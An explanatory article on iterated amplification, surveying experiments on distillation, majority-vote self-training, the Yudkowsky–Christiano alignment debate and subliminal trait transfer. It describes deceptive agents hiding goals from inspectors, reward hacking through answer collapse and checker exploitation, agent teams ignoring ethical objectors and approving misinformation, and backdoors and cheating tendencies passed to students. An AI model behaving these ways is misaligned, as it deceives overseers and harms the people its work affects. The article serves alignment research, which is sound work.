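The group therefore recovered some information that no single participant had. But Ought called its analysis exploratory, and checking an argument is easier than solving a problem from scratch. Christiano had argued that this difference is probably superficial, because people who can evaluate arguments together can construct them together much more easily. The experiments also used no machine learning, according to Owain Evans, who announced the results on LessWrong. He wrote that they aimed to find out whether iterated amplification and debate were viable.

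### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the whole loop in 2018 on small computing problems. In one, the agent received a permutation of 64 items, which is a rule that sends each item to a new position, and had to say where an item would be after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find where item 5 is after 12 applications, the overseer asks the agent where it is after six. If the agent says position 20, the overseer asks where an item starting at position 20 is after six applications, and gives that as the answer.

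Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The overseer answered sample questions with the agent's help, and the system recorded each subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model learned from these records to predict the overseer's decisions.
3. The second model took the overseer's place and answered many more questions with the agent's help.
4. The agent learned to give those answers directly, in a single step.

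At first the agent answered at random, so the overseer got only the simplest questions right. The agent learned those answers, which allowed the overseer to answer slightly harder questions each round. When the task was to apply a permutation repeatedly, the agent first learned to handle two or three applications, then four to seven, and eventually up to 63. Developers used the overseer's way of splitting questions only to produce training data, so the trained agent could find its own method.

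The table lists the five tasks. The last column gives the number of calls to the overseer, a hand-written program that could split each kind of question.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where is an item after *k* applications? | Apply the rule half as many times, twice over | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Look up the definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
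| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains this point? | Find a point nearer to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step on the route and ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total over all entries that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0 and then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

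For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on correct answers, and it needed tens of millions of them. The agent trained with iterated amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly, using tens of thousands of calls to the overseer and no correct answers to the full questions. It needed less outside help, but it still trained on a very large number of answers that the system generated itself. Generating them roughly doubled the computation per question.

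The experiment was simpler than real work in more ways than using a program in place of a person. The researchers could compute the right answers, which let them measure progress. They also started with a set of questions that covered all the subquestions the agent would have to answer. For a real task, developers would have to build such a set, including subquestions that nobody had thought of in advance.

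That experiment is eight years old, and its agent was a small network that didn't use ordinary language. *D-CORE* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that use software tools. A model splits a request into subtasks, works through them, and then trains on its own record of doing so, without a stronger model to teach it. However, the model can see a reference solution while it prepares this training data, and this was the most important factor in splitting tasks well. The method therefore teaches a model to split up tasks that somebody already knows how to do.

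### Small errors multiply

Splitting a question makes the group more capable but less reliable. If an answer depends on ten calls, each with a 1% chance of error, and any error spoils it, the group is wrong 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99^10). An agent that copies the group faithfully has the same error rate. If the next group makes ten calls to this new agent, it is wrong 63% of the time, and after a third round the group is almost always wrong.

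The 2018 experiment showed a mild version of this. The agent was always less accurate than the group it was imitating. The group was slightly less accurate than the agent had been on questions one level simpler, because it needed several of the agent's answers to all be right. The losses stayed small because the tasks had exact answers and the program could return "?" when subanswers contradicted one another.

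Christiano's general remedy is to alternate capability amplification with reliability amplification, such as the approval vote among three agents. Each vote reduces the agent's capability somewhat, so the loop makes progress only if the two kinds of step together leave it both more capable and more reliable.

Suppose each capability step adds Δ′ to the agent's capability and multiplies its error rate by R′, while each reliability step subtracts Δ from its capability and divides its error rate by R. Developers carry out *m* capability steps and *n* reliability steps. The agent ends up more capable if *m*Δ′ > *n*Δ, so the ratio *n*/*m* has to be below Δ′/Δ. It ends up more reliable if R^*n* > R′^*m*. Taking logarithms, this means that *n*/*m* has to be above log R′/log R. A suitable ratio exists only if log R′/log R is smaller than Δ′/Δ, which rearranges to

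Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Suppose a capability step adds three units of capability and makes errors ten times as common, while a vote removes one unit and cuts errors by a factor of 3.16. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 3/1, or 3, and the right side is 1/0.5, or 2, so the condition holds. Two capability steps add six units and multiply the error rate by 100, while five votes remove five units and divide the error rate by about 316. The agent ends up one unit more capable and makes less than a third as many errors.

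If the agents share many of their mistakes, each vote might cut errors by a factor of only 1.5. The right side then rises to about 5.7 and the condition fails. Undoing the errors from two capability steps would take 12 votes, which would reduce capability by 12 units when the steps had added only six. Developers therefore couldn't make the agent more capable while keeping it reliable.

In the best case, two good agents always outvote a bad one, and a vote reduces an error rate of ε to about 3ε². This cuts errors by a factor of 33 when ε is 1% and by a factor of more than 3,000 when ε is 0.01%, so the condition is certain to hold if errors start out rare enough. But Christiano expected real agents to be worse at recognising bad proposals, so that each vote would cut errors by a roughly constant factor. Mistakes made by the overseer or introduced by training also limit how reliable the agents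 can become. He thought the condition was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

### The majority vote as a teacher

Training can pass the gain from a majority vote on to a single model. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves this for an ensemble, a group of models that votes on each answer. The ensemble answers a set of new questions, and a single model of the same kind learns from its written reasoning. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, and the single model keeps the ensemble's guaranteed error rate. Replacing the ensemble with one model would save a lot of computation with the largest open models, where even one copy takes terabytes of memory to store. However, the theorem covers only one round of voting and training.

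Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Christiano thought this would tolerate an overseer's mistakes better than imitation would. If an overseer misjudges an action at random 1% of the time, the action's average reward changes by only about 0.01, so the agent still learns to avoid terrible actions. An agent trained to imitate that overseer would make the same mistakes 1% of the time.

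Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the majority vote as the reward. Their model attempted each question 64 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and trained the model on 32 of the attempts, with a reward of 1 for each attempt that matched that answer and 0 for each that didn't. The updated model's answers supplied the next vote, so each update was a small round of amplification by voting and distillation by training.

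The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The scores are for single attempts, and an episode is one stage of training on the question set.

| Questions | Before | After | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% | 80 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% | 30 |
| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% | 10 |
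| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | – |

The model trained on the test questions without the answers. Training on one set of mathematics problems also raised its scores on the other sets, so it had not simply memorised its own votes.

Voting among copies of the original model could not have produced these results. On MATH-500, the original model's majority vote over 64 attempts was right 66.4% of the time, and the trained model did better than that in a single attempt. With a smaller model on AMC, a single attempt after training beat the original majority vote by more than 20 percentage points. As the model improved, its majority votes became more accurate, which gave it better answers to train on.

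Some of this improvement probably wasn't mathematical, since a model can gain a lot just by learning to finish its answer in the required format. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 22.3% on the hardest. Such a small difference suggests that something other than difficulty was holding it back. After training, it scored 71.2% and 39.2%, and its answers to the easiest questions were about a quarter of their former length. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on hard questions to a lack of prior knowledge, which voting can't supply.

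### Why wrong votes can still teach

On AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The rewards were more accurate than the votes because most wrong answers don't match a wrong vote, so they correctly get no reward. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten attempts give 4 three times, 7 once and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 4, so training wrongly rewards three attempts and wrongly withholds a reward from one. The other six attempts correctly get nothing. Rewards are most accurate when a model's wrong answers are scattered, as a weak model's often are.

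Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found a further reason, which is that a training step combines many questions into one update to the model. In their measurements, a question's own share of the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in how the model answered it, so the other questions could outweigh a wrong vote. In one batch of 256 questions, 76 had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

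This works if the wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions. Four times as many questions then give four times as much useful signal but only twice as much error. In all five models tested, training on votes and training on correct answers produced updates in the same average direction. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards didn't change that direction. But when Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share according to answer length, the direction changed completely. As with a simple vote, shared mistakes do far more damage than frequent but unrelated ones. Even in the runs where the errors cancelled, the model trained on correct answers ended ahead of the one trained on votes.

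### Where training on votes stops

If training on votes continues long enough, it usually destroys the model's accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among 32 attempts per question, using 16 questions per step. On three sets of held-out problems, the model's accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level. When the model was trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, the peak came after 400 to 600 steps, roughly halfway through the first pass. Accuracy then collapsed, while a model trained on correct answers continued to improve.

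For every question, the collapsed model produced almost random text followed by the same final answer. This earns the highest possible reward because its answers always agree with each other. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained on science questions gave the final answer 0 to two quite different problems at step 846. Its written reasoning had reached the correct result both times (68.4 grams of sucrose in one case), but it still answered 0 and received full reward.

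*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent collapse by tuning the training settings. It compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's own confidence. All five improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. Even with the most stable settings, collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

They also show why voting tends to reinforce whatever the model already prefers. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer, a full update raises it to

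*p* e^(1/β) / (*p* e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the right answer has 35%. After three full updates, the wrong answer's probability is 93% and the right answer's is about 4%. A vote among later versions of the model would hardly ever recover it. Real training moves more gradually, but in the same direction.

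*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error from bad luck in sampling, where the answer the model gives most often is right but loses a vote among a few attempts by chance. Taking more attempts fixes the bad luck but not this kind of error.

Even so, training on a wrong vote can help with other questions. When He and colleagues trained a model on single problems using one of the confidence rewards, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of 25. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred. But training on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training set.

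With the same 600 training steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. A model may have a slight general bias, perhaps towards short answers or a particular number. The vote on each problem strengthens the model's preference on that problem, but the votes on all the problems can strengthen the general bias. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on an answer to it, and the bias has more time to grow and can take over first.

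In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where δ is the initial size of the bias, λ measures how strongly it affects each answer, and G is larger when the model is less sure of its answers. Doubling λ therefore cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter. In a small Transformer, removing the shared bias prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was much less useful for forecasting. Its predictions for individual runs were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

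Developers can stop training early, but they need some questions with known answers to tell when performance peaks. They can also train on a small set of questions, which helps with those questions but doesn't lead to continuing improvement. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewords each question and uses votes on both versions, which makes training more stable because an answer has to hold up under both wordings.

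An outside check addresses the cause more directly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round, and uses software tools to correct it. In a study by He and colleagues, the model checked its own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The method depends on checking being easier than the task, and in Countdown, checking the arithmetic is far easier than finding the combination. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checker, but the checks then became more accurate again and its real performance kept rising. One model trained this way went from just over 60% to more than 80%.

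### Learning from a weak critic

A group can use a critic instead of voting on answers. The critic's comments help a stronger agent revise its work. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could learn to do without the critic. In the first test, with no further training, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 followed detailed instructions correctly 61.6% of the time. This rose to 72.1% when it revised its answers using criticism from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. On difficult science questions, the score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

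The critic could be much worse at the task than the model it was helping. On 60 competition problems, a critic that solved 40% raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of only two problems. Jin and colleagues didn't test how well the stronger models revised their answers without a critic, so some of the gain may have come from having a second try.

The improvement was trained into the model using two versions of it, one that could see the critique and one that couldn't. At each word of an answer, training made the second version's predictions more like the first's. The updated model then wrote new answers, the critic commented on them, and the process repeated.

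On instruction-following, the score rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% over two passes through the training data. It had already reached 68.1% by step 8 of 26, a little over halfway through the first pass, and later steps added very little. The gain was about two-thirds of what the critic had achieved without training, though this comparison is approximate because the researchers had fine-tuned the critic in the meantime.

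On science questions, a different pair of models went through ten rounds. The stronger model started at 38.2%, reached 42.7% in the sixth round and fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The test had only 121 questions, so the rise to the peak was about five more correct answers. The peak is also probably inflated, because it is the best of ten scores on the same questions.

Training the critic required an answer key, although the critic itself didn't have to know the answers. The training procedure kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a separate check for relevance. Without an answer key, developers would have to judge which critiques had helped, and misleading ones can do harm. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, 16 attempts at each science question were slightly less likely to include a correct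 answer than 16 attempts with no critic.

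## Does the process preserve alignment?

Greater capability is useful only if the agent keeps trying to do what the overseer wants. The argument that it will is by induction. If the first agent is aligned, a group of aligned agents is also aligned, and training produces a new agent that copies the group faithfully, then the new agent is aligned too and the next round can start from it. If these conditions hold in every round, the agent stays aligned however long the loop runs.

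Small risks in each round add up. If each round has a 95% chance of preserving alignment and lost alignment is never restored, the chance that the agent is still aligned after ten rounds is about 60%. To keep that chance at 95%, each round would have to preserve alignment about 99.5% of the time.

### An aligned agent to start from

Developers might get an aligned first agent by training it to imitate a trustworthy person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, debated this with Christiano in 2018. The idea excited Yudkowsky because an exact imitation of a good person would have that person's aims and no others. But he thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming the person. A human is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Likewise, a system that exactly imitated a person would need all that person's abilities on top of its own. So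 developers would need a very powerful AI system, whose aims nobody had checked, before they could begin.

They discussed a way around this that resembles the mixed crowd. Developers would train perhaps a million different predictors of what a person would write, hoping that at least one was optimizing only for accurate prediction. Where the predictors disagreed, developers would ask the real person and drop the predictors that did badly.

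Yudkowsky worked out how slow this could be. A malicious predictor that needs to corrupt only a billion messages out of a quadrillion can shift just a millionth of its probability onto false messages, so each comparison with the real person is very weak evidence against it. He estimated that it would take seven million comparisons to reach odds of a thousand to one, and 14 million if many of the million predictors did the same. If each comparison takes a person one day, 14 million would take about 38,000 years. Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce the number to a small constant for each bad predictor, but by then he had become pessimistic, for other reasons, about training such crowds.

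### Can a group have aims that its members lack?

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the claim that a group of aligned agents is aligned. He compared the group to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling symbols to produce replies in fluent Chinese. Searle argued that following the rules doesn't amount to understanding. Yudkowsky took the room as a whole to understand Chinese, but pointed out that the person inside still couldn't order the food they like in Chinese. He argued that, in the same way, if a group works out something that none of its members understands, their good intentions don't influence how the group uses it.

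He asked Christiano to imagine agents that each run for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He then asked whether a long series of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they did it by passing along notes that none of them understood, none of them could tell whether the resulting design was good or harmful.

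Christiano agreed that combining aligned agents doesn't automatically produce an aligned system. He argued that misalignment has specific causes and appears when something in the system searches hard for results that score well by a standard other than the overseer's. He therefore hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing such a search, and repeat.

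He accepted that well-meaning members could still start such a search. A group might run an evolutionary search for the plan its members rate most highly, and Yudkowsky expected a capable search to find plans that manipulated the raters. Christiano had described a more innocent route in his work on security amplification. One agent asks what the user wants, another writes a description, and a third works out which behaviour would best fit it. Each step seems sensible, but the group is now pursuing a fixed description, including any mistakes in it, instead of staying open to correction. Christiano concluded that good sense wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and that the overseer would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous.

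To win the argument, Christiano would have to show how to solve hard problems by splitting them up, without any such search, and Yudkowsky would have to identify a necessary task that a group can do only by running a process none of its members understands. Christiano thought they disagreed mainly about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and suggested experiments on simple tasks for which they predicted different results. Later successes by teams of agents, such as Cogentic's proofs, don't settle the matter, because the agents already knew a lot of mathematics.

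### Teams that behaved worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running the same model. In one setting, the agents were consultants who emailed one another and wrote proposals for clients. The ten client briefs came from cases in which US regulators had punished companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted more profit. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending, and later paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle the case. In the other setting, the agents were programmers who built a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

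The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1. For the consultants, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed principles adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the programmers, it measured how much misinformation the recommender promoted or how many sepsis cases the system missed.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
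|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more of the consultancy briefs, which raised their ethics scores, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap with Opus 4.1. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also preferred the single agents' proposals on ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38.

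Splitting up the work was part of the cause. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those that only prepared financial projections or searched the web did not. Other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then left the objectors off later ones. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a balanced ranking algorithm approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation. Adding simple reviews didn't close the gap.

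These results support Yudkowsky's claim that good members don't guarantee a good group, but not his explanation. The members could easily understand the tasks, but they failed at ordinary coordination. The newer model nearly closed the gap on two of the three tasks, so training individual agents better can help, but not reliably. Shen and colleagues didn't find the same consistent gap in OpenAI's models, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team.

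### Can corrigible agents repair the damage?

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's argument that small errors wouldn't build up over many rounds. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so one with a distorted version of the overseer's preferences will tend to pass the distortion on. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own differ. For example, if it has overestimated how much the overseer cares about speed, it will want the next agent to get this right. Christiano compared the result to a basin, in which an agent that starts anywhere near full corrigibility tends to move closer to it.

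He expected each agent in a group to be corrigible towards the agent that asked it a question, so that the members would correct one another.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract picture of how engineers improve a design by testing it, working out what went wrong and fixing it. On this view, corrigibility matters because an agent that isn't corrigible would have reasons to interfere with that process. If that is right, an agent's willingness to be corrected doesn't improve it unless someone also finds the fault and knows what to change. In Shen and colleagues' teams, some members found the fault, but the others carried on anyway.

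### Copying the answers without the aims

The induction's final claim is that training copies the group faithfully. But training compares only outputs, so it doesn't distinguish agents that give the same answers for different reasons. One agent might answer as the group would because it wants to help the overseer. Another might do so because it has some other goal and has worked out that developers keep agents that imitate the group well. The second agent could behave differently once it saw a chance to pursue its goal.

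Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that the cube ends up solved, but it is much harder to check that the program has no other effects, such as sending mobile phone signals by switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would not add side effects like this, but a copy that only seems right to a human judge might.

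Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped that the amplified group, being smarter than the agent in training, could inspect the agent's internal workings and recognise actions chosen for a hidden purpose. Developers would also need ways to find situations where an agent was most likely to behave badly. He wrote that he would largely give up on the approach if either proved impossible.

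In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger proposes two additions to the loop based on this hope. In **intermittent oversight**, the group Amp(M) examines the agent M each time the training target changes, looking for deception or other dangerous behaviour by studying M's internal workings and trying to provoke failures. The group is always at least as strong as any target that M has learned to imitate. M could still become stronger than those targets by finding a more compact way to do the same work, which it has to do for training to be practical. Even an agent weaker than the group might escape detection, because hiding deception could be easier than detecting it. The checks therefore have to be frequent enough to catch deception before the agent gets good at hiding it.

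Hubinger suggests that the group could look for myopia instead of looking for deception directly. A myopic agent chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to what the ideal group would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. Such an agent has no reason to deceive anyone for a later benefit, and checking for myopia may be easier than proving that an agent has no hidden plan. Myopia could also prevent a subtler fault, in which an agent gives simpler and less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict.

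The other addition, **relaxed adversarial training**, makes the inspection part of training. Developers reward M both for matching the group and for lowering the group's estimate of the chance that M will cause a catastrophe. This could stop M from developing a bad aim, whereas developers who wait until after training to inspect M can only reject it. But M could also lower the estimate by becoming harder to interpret, so the method depends heavily on how well the group understands M.

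### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass its faults to a student model even when every answer it gives is harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes how they gave a teacher a liking for owls and had it continue sequences of whole numbers. A student trained on the numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal. Students trained on numbers from malicious teachers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

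Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told the teacher to love a particular animal, asked it for three-digit numbers and discarded replies that contained anything else. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the instruction. In the most successful of the settings that used the model's usual opening instruction, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

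Cloud compares a neural network to pins joined by strings of different weights. Pulling one string in the student to match the teacher also pulls other parts of the student closer to the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) gives a more exact account. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to predict those numbers acquires nearly the same shift, and so the same preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

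Different models represent cats by different directions, which would explain why the original researchers found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. The owl preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for instance. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that the effect can occur without a shared base. They used small models whose training histories they could compare. Among students that chose the teacher's animal more often than any control student did, the median rise in the probability of that animal was 35.3 percentage points with the same base model, 6.0 when the models shared only their starting weights, and 0.8 when they shared neither starting weights nor the order of their training data. Iterated amplification would normally reuse one base model from round to round, and traits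 pass most easily between models with the same base.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of weights to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they left out the model's usual opening instruction at test time. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

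Teachers can pass on more serious traits than a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed on a skill and a tendency to cheat in a chess game that the model couldn't win honestly. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give harmful responses on medicine or sport, then had them answer ordinary requests. A separate model removed answers that looked bad before the students trained on the rest.

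| Trait | What the student trained on | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly (Dubiński and colleagues) | Answers to unrelated requests | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Tries to cheat at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | Number sequences | 10.9% | 100% | 58.3% |
| Gives misaligned answers (Askin and colleagues) | Answers that passed a safety filter | 6.7% | 83.3% | 57.6% |

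Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student trained only on numbers, but it answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French and none of those with men's names. A flaw limited to rare inputs could therefore spread from one round to the next without appearing in the training data or in most tests.

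Training can also pass good aims from teacher to student. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, misalignment fell almost to the level of the original model, even when the training data was unrelated to safety. The students regained alignment more completely than they had lost it, possibly because the original models had already received extensive safety training. This gives Christiano's basin some experimental support, provided that the teacher is aligned.

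### Biases that grow over generations

A bias can grow even if nobody puts it there. Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, borrow a model from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. An agent sees data *d* from its predecessor and judges how likely each possible habit *h* is to lie behind it, using

P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × P₀(h).

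p(d | h) measures how well the habit explains the data, and P₀(h) measures how strongly the agent leaned towards the habit before seeing any data. The agent then produces new data from the habit it finds most likely. Every generation starts with the same leaning, so it counts again each time. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations the agents settle completely on a habit that their initial leaning favoured.

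As a simplified example, suppose two habits explain the initial data equally well, but the agents favour one of them 55 to 45. If each generation passes on its beliefs intact and the next applies the same bias again, the odds in favour of that habit grow by a factor of 55/45 each time. Its probability reaches 88% after ten generations and 98% after 20.

Language models behaved much like this when Ren and colleagues asked them to invent acronyms. Each generation was given the previous generation's examples and wrote 20 more. When four of the 20 starting acronyms were common English words, common words eventually made up 93.5% of the output. When two were, the share still grew, but only to 43.8%.

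Preference training showed a similar pattern. A Llama 2 model repeatedly wrote answers, and another model judged which were more helpful. The answers got longer as training went on, because the model already had a bias towards length. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but demanding very short answers did make them less helpful. The researchers could correct this bias because they knew what it was.

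### What a filter lets through

Filtering between rounds removes the faults the filter can detect. Suppose 10 of 100 answers have a visible fault, another 10 have a hidden one, and the filter catches 9 of the visible faults. Hidden faults make up half of all faults before filtering and 10 of the 11 that remain afterwards. The next agent learns from better answers overall, but nearly all the remaining faults are ones the filter will miss again.

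In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, models had to work out which objects switched on a light, and the prompt nudged them towards the rule that an object called "screen" did not. The eight starting examples fitted equally well with or without this rule. With no check, an early version of GPT-3.5 drifted over repeated rounds until its rules explained an average of only 4.8 of the eight examples. When a program tested the rules against the examples each round, the average rose to 7.7, but the share of runs that ended with the screen rule also rose, from 70% to 80%. The researchers wanted this bias to grow, but the program would have accepted a harmful one just as easily.

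A hidden fault spreads faster if it makes an answer look better. For instance, an answer that conceals its uncertainty may pass the filter more often than an honest one. Suppose 95% of such answers pass and 80% of honest ones do, and each new agent produces the two kinds in the same proportions as the answers that passed. If 5% of answers have the fault at the start, about 23% have it after ten rounds and 62% after 20. Heavy selection with a reward model favours whatever the model overrates for the same reason, but here the selection affects what the next agent learns.

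With subliminal learning, the fault may not be visible in any single answer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. The paraphrases passed an accuracy check, but students trained on those from a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase for eagles was 11.1 points, and the difference for owls could have been chance.

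Askin and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them. A filter removed 15–20% of the student's answers for being misaligned, but the student ended up just as misaligned as it did without the filter.

Better filters may catch some of this. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at recognising which ones were linked to a trait. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports more success with a test based on the probabilities a base model assigns to the text. Given 30 sequences, the test scored 0.96 at separating an owl-lover's numbers from a train-lover's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models told to sort the sequences scored 0.61 and 0.68. But the test scored only 0.70 at separating an owl-lover's numbers from ordinary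 ones, which is closer to what a developer searching for an unknown trait would have to do.

### From round one to round ten

Suppose seven of the ten agents in a group are aligned. A suitable voting rule can keep the other three from deciding what the group does, as long as the seven recognise good work and don't share blind spots. Developers then train a single agent on the group's answers and fill the next group with copies of it. If the new agent has a flaw, every copy has it too, so there is no longer a majority to rely on.

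The aligned majority in round one can therefore make the first training answers mostly good, but it can't ensure that the new agent adopts the aims behind them, or that it picks up no traits from the other three agents through text they helped write. Developers could keep some variety by training several agents from different base models each round. This should also weaken subliminal learning, but it would cost more.

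The chance of having an aligned agent by round ten then depends largely on whether later rounds can fix earlier failures. Suppose again that each round has a 5% chance of making an aligned agent misaligned, but that half of all misaligned agents are corrigible enough, and their flaws visible enough, for the next round to fix them. The chance of having an aligned agent then settles at about 91%, instead of falling to 60% by round ten and continuing to drop. This recovery doesn't happen if a misaligned agent hides its flaw, because copies of that agent make up the group that trains and inspects its successor.

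Developers could guard against this by saving an early agent they have good reason to trust and using it to inspect or retrain later ones. Askin and colleagues showed that retraining by an aligned teacher can work. But their teachers and students were versions of the same model with similar abilities, whereas an agent saved from round one would have to correct one that had been through nine more rounds of improvement.
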